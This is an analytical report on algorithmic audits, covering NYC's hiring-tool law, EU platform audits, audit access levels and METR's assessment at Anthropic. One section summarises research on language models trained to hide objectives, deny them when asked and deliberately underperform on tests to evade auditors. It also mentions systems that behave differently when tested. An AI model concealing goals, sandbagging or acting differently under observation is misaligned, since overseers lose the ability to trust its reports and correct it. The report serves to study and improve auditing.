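The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not count. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains how the rules narrowed the phrase "substantially assist or replace". An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The call centre is covered because no recruiter reads a CV that scores below 0.6. If the employer claimed that its recruiters gave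 the score and a typing test equal weight, an outsider could not easily disprove this.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether they fall within the law (NYSSCPA, *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*, 2024). Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited a few dozen vendors, described employers who kept using a tool because they reasoned that it did not entirely replace human judgement. When an employer's website has no audit on it, the public cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

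### The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The auditors tested the complaints line by calling the city's 311 number. DLA Piper reports that 75% of those calls went to the wrong place instead of the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a commentary from a consultancy that sells bias audits, one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

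The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the auditors' independence, the data and methods, the quality of the audits and the way companies posted them. One company may account for several of the 17. The 32 companies came from lists of employers whose audits researchers and campaigners had already found, so both reviews left out employers that had posted nothing. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement with the city's technology office for expert help, but used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

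The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources restricted it to acting on complaints. The first claim is weak because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her, and a missing notice is itself a violation. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

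The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises employers to inventory their hiring tools. In May, Hoodline (2026) reported on a council bill for a city AI watchdog, with seven listed sponsors. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The larger staff removes the department's stated reason for not looking for violators, but they still need to know which employers use the tools.

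Better enforcement would not fix a flaw in how the ratios are calculated. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Suppose the vendor screens applicants for two clients, one hiring for a call centre and the other for a warehouse, and 200 men and 200 women apply for each job. For the call centre, 100 men and 70 women pass, so the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's. For the warehouse, 80 men and 104 women pass, so the men's rate is 0.77 of the women's. Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. When the data are merged, 180 of 400 men and 174 of 400 women pass, a ratio of 0.97, which the vendor could post for both clients.

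*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, SB5, that borrows from New York's Local Law 144 but replaces the audit with written notices, starting in October 2027. In Illinois, since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use AI in employment decisions without telling employees. A regulator can enforce the Illinois law against discriminatory results, which is not possible under Local Law 144. Employers in Illinois still need some kind of test to know whether they are breaking the law.

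### The American measures of 2026

Several newer American measures, including Virginia's HB 797, concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of these companies. California's SB 813 concerns outside bodies that would verify AI systems, and the state's AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors, due by January 2029. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for independent assessment.

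An annual audit produces a report on a company whatever the result. A verification body sells certification that a product meets a requirement. That certification is valuable, so a developer might look for a lenient body. A register tells the public which auditors are practising and lets the state remove them. None of these changes who pays the auditor unless the law does so separately. A rule that requires only an "independent" assessor would allow a firm that the same developer had hired for ten years in a row.

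*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found that legislators had paid more attention to auditors' independence than to their qualifications, methods or quality control, and that some proposals did not even define independence. Local Law 144 did define it, so the Comptroller's staff could find potential violations of the definition.

Government agencies can also assess models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports on agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated similar earlier agreements. A government examiner does not need to be paid by the developer, but it still needs the developer's cooperation when the testing depends on an agreement.

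The public may not learn what the government tests for. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House would share its framework for vetting frontier models only with a select group of companies. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But if the standard is also secret, outsiders can't tell what passing means.

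The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so a short-staffed agency would be little obstacle to release. The framework would rely on private assessors, though the market for them hardly exists yet. The institute replies that with about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. That argument works for five companies but would not extend to hiring software, where examiners would face many vendors and thousands of employers, each with its own threshold.

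### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes these audits as a check on whether platforms apply their content moderation policies. The audits also cover other duties in the Act, such as assessing the risks that a platform's design creates for society.

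The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as in New York, but the Act sets more conditions. In the 12 months before and after an audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the matters under audit. Nobody may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The Act differs most from New York's law in what follows a bad finding. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", she must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. The platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential material. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover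 for breaking the Act. In Bovens's terms, the Act provides for explanation, debate and possible consequences, whereas Local Law 144 mostly provides information.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that when companies must buy audits regularly, the audits settle into forms that suit the auditors and the companies. They become quite different from the investigations by academics and journalists that gave algorithm auditing its name, and the most critical methods may be hard to include. The Act partly makes up for this by giving approved researchers a right to certain platform data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a similar right for hiring software, which would let researchers study questions that no client would pay a firm to answer.

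### Legal risks for outsiders, and a safe harbour

Without such a right, an academic who wants to test the call centre's screen can send it invented applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the earlier example, where 25% of women and 33% of men passed, she would need about 500 applications from each sex, or a fifth of what the employer receives in a year. Somebody would notice, and the recruiters would waste time on invented applicants. Researchers have run such tests by spreading the applications across many employers. The largest earlier study of hiring decisions that Bommasani and colleagues cite sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Even a study of that size can't easily separate the software's effect from the recruiters'.

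Testing a website with invented applicants usually breaks its terms of use. For years American researchers feared that this could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A group of them sued because they wanted to create false profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

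A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account. A small research group may give up when it gets the first lawyer's letter, even if it has a good chance of winning in court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition of that research concerns security flaws, so a test for racial bias may not qualify.

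In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues respond to these risks by asking AI companies for a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing their findings, and a technical promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Companies need a way to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, so the proposal would let universities or non-profits vouch for people, or give a fair appeal to anyone whose account a company closes.

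A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, so if the vendor promised not to sue, the employer that received the invented applications still could. A statute could protect the researcher against both, with conditions such as a limit on the number of applications and a ban on copying other people's data. Legislators would also need to decide whether she must warn the vendor before publishing, and how far in advance. A short delay gives the vendor time to fix the fault, but without a time limit the vendor would control publication.

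Data donation avoids the need to invent applicants. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, reports that some critics obtained data on large populations by asking the people affected to hand over their own records. A union could collect results from real applicants to the call centre. People who felt wronged would be more likely to send in their results, so the sample could exaggerate the rejection rate. The union would do better to ask everyone on an existing membership list.

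### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that outsiders can change products comes from tests of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but about darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time, depending on the product.

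Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after publication, and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified about 31% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 23%, similar to the named companies' rates in the first audit.

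The comparison suggests that being named mattered, but it covers only five companies, and the three named ones weren't chosen at random. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers used, so some of the improvement may be limited to those faces. The follow-up measured product accuracy, which engineers can improve without losing a customer. A vendor whose clients like a screen that rejects carers would have less reason to change it.

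*The Fall of an Algorithm* offers broader evidence from cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm altogether. It describes large, targeted audits as a highly effective way for critics to get algorithms abandoned. Because it starts from abandoned algorithms, it can explain how audits contributed but not how often audits have no effect.

### The case against relying on audits

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* objected that "algorithmic audit" had no settled definition. The term might mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data, so a company can advertise a self-assessment as if it were an independent review. More detailed rules could help, but they create another risk, because an audit can meet a standard and still give false assurance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses this risk in audits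 of software that interprets DNA evidence, and cites Local Law 144 as another case where an audit can comply with the law without fully testing for bias.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore recommends that regulators ask for evidence about meaningful outcomes where a system is used, instead of prescribing a fixed procedure. That would catch the problem of merged positions, but it would also give a vendor and a friendly auditor more freedom to decide which outcomes are meaningful. Fixed requirements allowed the Comptroller's staff to go through 32 companies and find violations the city had missed. Requiring a short calculation, while leaving the auditor free to examine anything else she finds troubling, would keep most of the advantages of both approaches.

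A shortage of competent auditors makes every scheme harder. One audit of a vendor's tool can serve hundreds of employers, so fewer auditors are needed, but it will miss how each employer uses the threshold. The AI Now Institute says audits put most of the work of holding algorithms to account on those with the fewest resources. This objection applies more strongly to audits by volunteers and campaigners than to audits a vendor must pay for. A levy on vendors, distributed by a regulator as in Gujarat, would partly answer it.

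The AI Now Institute also fears that audits entrench the power of the technology industry, which has taken a leading role in auditing, and distract from more structural remedies. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes how this might happen, with an organisation whose system has passed pointing to the certificate whenever anyone complains. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It considers New York's law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

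The danger that an audit will serve as cover is greatest where a law rewards a company for having been audited. Connecticut's SB5 lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This could reward honest work if the court reads the test closely, but it would protect the employer regardless of the test's quality if the court merely notes that the test exists. An audit is less useful as cover when the full report is public, the auditor names what she did not examine and the applicant can still sue. New York's experience gives little reason to expect these conditions to change employers' behaviour unless a regulator looks for violations.

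Auditing public bodies is also difficult because the system's operator may belong to the same government that orders the audits. A paper at FAccT 2026, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argues the thesis in its title, *Algorithm auditing policies rest on flawed assumptions about public sector systems*. One common assumption is that a public body knows which systems it runs and will disclose them. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools, and that some of its risk assessments are voluntary. *Access Denied* (2025) finds that governments rarely share information about their algorithms despite freedom of information laws. In 2020 the British government dropped a biased algorithm from its immigration service after a legal challenge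 and never released further information about it.

A public agency can refuse to buy a vendor's system, an advantage that an outside auditor lacks. *Applied and Filtered* recommends that agencies require enough documents, operating data and evaluation results for an independent assessment before they deploy a system. The vendor has less reason to provide these after the agency has signed the contract.

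## Deciding what the auditor must be allowed to see

A contract that promises an auditor "access to the system" could give her only a web form that returns scores, or it could let her work in the vendor's office and open every file. Most vendors would rather offer the web form. How much more access the auditor needs depends on the claim she has to check.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets her inspect the model's weights and internal computations, and retrain the model to see how it changes. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents, the vendor's own tests and the records of the system in use. There are also grey-box arrangements, in which she sees only some of the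 model's internal numbers.

### What an auditor of the screening model could find out

Suppose the vendor gives the auditor an account that returns a score for any application she submits. She wants to check the claim that, in version 3.2, a two-year career gap lowers no score by more than 0.02, so she submits pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. A single pair with a bigger drop refutes the claim. If she finds none, she can say only that violations are rare. Let r be the share of pairs that would violate the claim. The chance of seeing no violation in n random pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 3,000 pairs without a violation, she can be 95% confident that r is below 1 in 1,000. The employer gets 5,000 applications a year, so a few applicants a year might still lose more than 0.02. The number could be higher if real applications are unlike the ones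 she invented.

Black-box access also hides which part of the system produced a low score. The CV reader may have dropped a qualification, or a filter may have rejected the application before the model scored it. The auditor can try to explain a score by changing one field at a time, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which such explanations misidentified the cause. They also cite research in which a developer could rig a system to give innocent explanations for harmful decisions. A vendor that knows the auditor's test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the fault.

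The auditor also cannot calculate the impact ratio from invented applications alone, because she needs to know who actually applies and whether they are women or men. Cen and Alur conclude that, once an auditor under New York's Local Law 144 knows the mix of applicants, it is not clear that she needs anything stronger than black-box access, because the law concerns selection rates and not how the tool arrives at them. The employer's applicant records are what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, so even this simple audit needs access to that information as well as black-box access to the tool.

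With the weights, the auditor can sometimes settle the question about career gaps for every possible applicant. Suppose the scoring model is of a simple type called logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the weight on a career gap is −0.1 per year, a two-year gap lowers z by 0.2. An applicant who would have scored 0.62 gets 0.57 and misses the interview. The largest possible drop is 0.05, from 0.525 to 0.475 near the middle of the scale, so the claim is false. If the weight were −0.03, the largest drop would be 0.015 and the claim would be true of all applicants, including future ones. The auditor can work this out without submitting any applications.

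Nobody can read a large neural network this way, and the language model behind the CV reader may have billions of weights. Other white-box methods still help. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would move the output most, so she can search for failures directly. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on commercial chatbots began as white-box attacks on a freely available model, which the attackers then tried on the commercial one. She can also test whether the model's internal values contain a particular fact. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a program trained on the chatbot's internal values can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of test conversations. The auditor could use the same test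 to check whether the CV reader's internal values contain an applicant's sex. A positive result would be harder to interpret, since those values can contain a fact that doesn't affect the output, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

The auditor needs outside-the-box access to answer questions about the vendor's intent or its right to use the records. An old test report may show that version 3.1 had the same fault and that an engineer complained about it. Such documents also improve her other tests by letting her concentrate on what the vendor never tried, and the vendor's code can save her weeks of rebuilding its set-up. The quality of this access varies widely. A two-page product summary and a complete archive of test results both count as documentation, and neither measures how the present model scores anyone.

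### Is black-box access a floor or a ceiling?

The title of the paper by Casper and colleagues suggests more disagreement with Cen and Alur than there is. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should get, but they acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions, determine whether they followed good practice or always provide what a harmed person needs for redress. They also cite Casper and colleagues for the point that looking inside a system may be more useful for correcting it. Casper and colleagues, in turn, include the ability to query the model in white-box access. Both groups would reject an audit based only on documents.

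Some of the remaining difference comes from how the two papers define "white-box access." Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code, which Casper and colleagues classify as "outside-the-box" access. When Cen and Alur warn that very broad access would let an auditor come close to rebuilding the product, they mean access under their broader definition.

Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues over where a regulator should start. Cen and Alur start with the least intrusive option and add access when the claim requires it. Their reasons are mostly practical. The same black-box test works on every vendor's product, even after a vendor changes its type of model. The auditor doesn't need to be an expert in that type, and she can test how the system would treat people who have not yet applied. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights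 to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Casper and colleagues worry that the minimum will become the norm, because developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

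Cen and Alur's starting point seems better for a yearly check of pass rates at thousands of employers, provided the auditor also gets the applicant records. It would be a poor rule for the rejected applicant's lawsuit, where what the vendor knew may matter, or for checking a claim that no applicant of a certain kind is disadvantaged.

Cen and Alur also show why the standard of proof affects what a vendor will disclose. If the auditor must presume that the screen complies until she proves otherwise, the vendor gains from giving her as little as possible. If she presumes that it does not comply, the vendor has to supply enough evidence to change her mind. Local Law 144 does not say which presumption applies or what period the historical data must cover, so an employer has little reason to hand over much of that data.

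### Four teams and a chatbot with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much different kinds of access help auditors. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The aim concerned reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training and often have odd biases. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, for instance that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a list of tricks. Further training made it conceal this aim when asked about it.

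Four teams had up to three days to audit a model with a hidden objective. They did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

The result is striking, but the sample is very small, and one team's failure could reflect its members or its luck. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. Some of their methods examined the model's internal computations, but others searched the training data, where the invented documents described the graders' preferences openly. A real vendor's training data is unlikely to describe its product's faults so clearly. In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer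 found that they could extract much of what the model had learned by having it write the user's side of the conversation. This requires no access to the weights, but it does require an interface that most companies don't offer the public.

In 2025, Anthropic built AI agents to play the same game. The agents found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. Their auditing agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful.

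*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another team could not reliably tell these from models that were simply weak. Black-box methods failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones well. Retraining a model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor relying on it would make false accusations.

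Access to a model's internals is therefore only as useful as the tools for reading them, and those tools are still unreliable for large language models. Retraining looks more useful, and a vendor would rarely allow it through an ordinary interface. The case for seeing training data depends much less on new techniques, since an auditor needs little more than patience to go through a table of employment records. These contests also used models that researchers had trained to hide something. The call centre's scoring model was not trained to do this, so if anything is hidden, a person at the vendor is probably hiding it.

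### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Few outsiders have seen as much of a government's model as the journalists who examined Rotterdam's. The city pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people a year, and from 2017 until 2021 it used machine learning to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The magazine WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports used freedom of information law to obtain the model and the data behind it for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, to turn 315 facts about a person into a risk score.

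Each part of this access exposed a different fault. The list of inputs included the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' impressions of people. With the model itself, the journalists could change one characteristic at a time and compare the scores. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. They also saw how the city had prepared its data. The model could not read caseworkers' written comments, so for some of them the city recorded only whether a comment existed, and praise counted the same as criticism. An outsider with black-box access might have noticed that comments raised the score and concluded that the caseworkers had written something damning.

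The journalists concluded that the model discriminated and was little better than choosing people at random. But the training data they had described people the city had investigated in the past, who may differ from others on benefits, so they could not fully determine how scores were distributed across everyone the city scored each year.

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fairer model. Smart Check assessed new welfare applications using only 15 characteristics, none of which was sex or nationality. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. They consulted experts and a council representing benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project. When an early version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others,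 the developers reweighted the training records, and the gap shrank.

Amsterdam dropped the model after a 2023 trial on about 1,600 real applications. New gaps had appeared, this time disadvantaging women and Dutch nationals, and the model was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation.

Amsterdam's own staff had complete access to the weights, code and training data, but their tests before the pilot did not predict its results. An auditor of the call centre could face the same problem. If her contract gives her full access at the vendor but none at the employer, she will know how the model treated last year's records but not how it treats this year's applicants. The comparison also favours Amsterdam because it set up a trial that could fail and accepted the result. In Rotterdam, the public learned most of the details after the city had stopped using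 the model.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report usually can't tell how much the auditor saw and how much she took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear in audits of companies that build the most capable AI. Higher levels require more access and leave fewer assumptions untested.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still assumes | What a good result supports |
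|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with black-box access to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no glaring faults in this system |
| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her | The company followed its stated practice in the areas she examined |
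| 3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, training data, and authority to look into any decision | Her monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Major concealment is unlikely |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, tested hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | No unknown method can defeat the checks | Even a determined, well-funded cheat would probably be caught |

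At level 1, an auditor might report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. She could not rule out that a more skilled tester would find this ability, or that the company had another system nobody told her about. At level 2, she would repeat some of the company's tests to check whether it had reported only the favorable ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible today. Their cost estimates, which are highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, around $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

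The scheme's best feature is the column of assumptions. An auditor who writes "we assumed that the logs we sampled were typical" gives readers something to dispute. But each level combines aspects of an audit that can vary independently. A single number would hide the fact that a team had excellent documents but very little access to the models, or months of interviews but no right to choose whom to interview. The prices are also far more than a vendor of call-centre software could pay each year. Its auditor could still borrow the idea and list what she saw, what she asked for and did not get, and what she had to assume.

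### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, has examined Anthropic under several arrangements. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

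METR saw much more for its assessment, published on 5 November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, doing the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided equipment and workspace. METR's access, which the press called employee-level, did not include unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

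METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had already acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its best estimate was just under 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

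METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. The public report did not reveal how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold. METR could see this because it also had the non-public version, which clearly shows the value of outside-the-box access.

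Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

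Readers can still see some figures. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR put the rate of progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, an outsider could accept that progress had probably sped up but could do little to choose between 1.4 and 2. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. Because the evidence had to be interpreted, the redactions prevented other experts from disagreeing with METR's judgement in detail.

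Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. The assessment resembles the second level of assurance in its length and its range of documents and interviews, but an auditor at that level is supposed to see records of how the company allocates its computing. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

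The October review was published in full, but its three authors had only one document to examine. A reader who compared the two reviews only by counting redactions would trust the wrong one.

### Trade secrets, personal data and secure rooms

The vendor will object that an auditor could leak its methods. An auditor who visits rival vendors could indeed carry ideas from one to the next without meaning to. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors. That reply is persuasive for a large laboratory that already trusts hundreds of engineers with its secrets, but less so for a firm of six people.

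Black-box access can reveal all of a simple model, although vendors sometimes treat it as revealing nothing. If the call centre's scoring model is a logistic regression on 20 facts, anyone who can see exact scores can convert each score s into the total behind it, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). Each query gives one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to find all 20 weights and the constant. Rounding the scores or limiting queries makes the model harder to copy but the audit less precise. Letting an auditor bound by contract inspect the weights on the vendor's premises may put the vendor's secrets at less risk than offering a public web form.

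Personal data raise a different objection, because the applicants are at risk rather than the vendor. Rotterdam's records included intimate facts about people on welfare, none of whom had agreed to let journalists study them. Deleting the name from a CV doesn't make it anonymous if it still lists the person's schools and employers. European data protection law allows an auditor to use such records only as far as is necessary and proportionate. That is a reason to control where she works and what she takes away, but a weak reason for an employer to refuse her the records altogether, because the law also protects applicants from discrimination.

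Security matters most for frontier models, because a thief could run the stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. A stolen model that screens call-centre applicants would be of little use to anyone except a competitor or an applicant trying to cheat.

Other industries have long faced these conflicts. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities. Companies considering a merger use "clean rooms", where a separate team examines confidential files and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, including monitored laptops and work on the company's premises. They add that the company should not be able to watch or influence the tests, or it could learn to pass them. This requirement is easy to overlook when the company owns the room, network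 and laptop.

Remote access can work too. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor can run almost any white-box test but cannot copy the weights. The interface needs careful design, because certain combinations of internal numbers would let her reconstruct the model. Under another proposal, the auditor writes her tests on a mock model and mock data, then sends them to the company to run on the real ones. For the call centre, this would keep every CV on the employer's servers, but someone would have to check that the employer ran the tests unaltered. Secure hardware might eventually protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, so far only on small systems not in commercial use. For some claims, cryptographic proofs might also allow checks while keeping the model secret.

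These arrangements protect what the auditor sees but do not settle what she may publish, which was the harder problem at Anthropic. A contract for the call centre could let the vendor remove weights, code and personal details from the report, but never the pass rates, the number of people in each group, or the lists of tests and of things it refused to show. An independent mediator could decide quickly whether a disputed passage is a real trade secret. If the vendor still withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts. A vendor that claimed to have trained 20 candidate models but refused to produce the log of its training runs would have to let the auditor report that it had not supported the claim.

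## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor who has examined every file in the vendor's office still does not know which file the employer's server loads. The vendor might show her version 3.2 while the call centre runs version 2.9, so her report would accurately describe a model the call centre does not use. This could be a mistake, or the vendor could do it on purpose. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) point out that a machine learning system could behave differently during tests than in use, as the software in Volkswagen cars did in the emissions scandal of 2015.

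Companies that host language models also have a commercial reason to swap in a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that some companies' versions of the model Kimi K2 were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used tools. Either cost-cutting or carelessly chosen settings could explain the difference.

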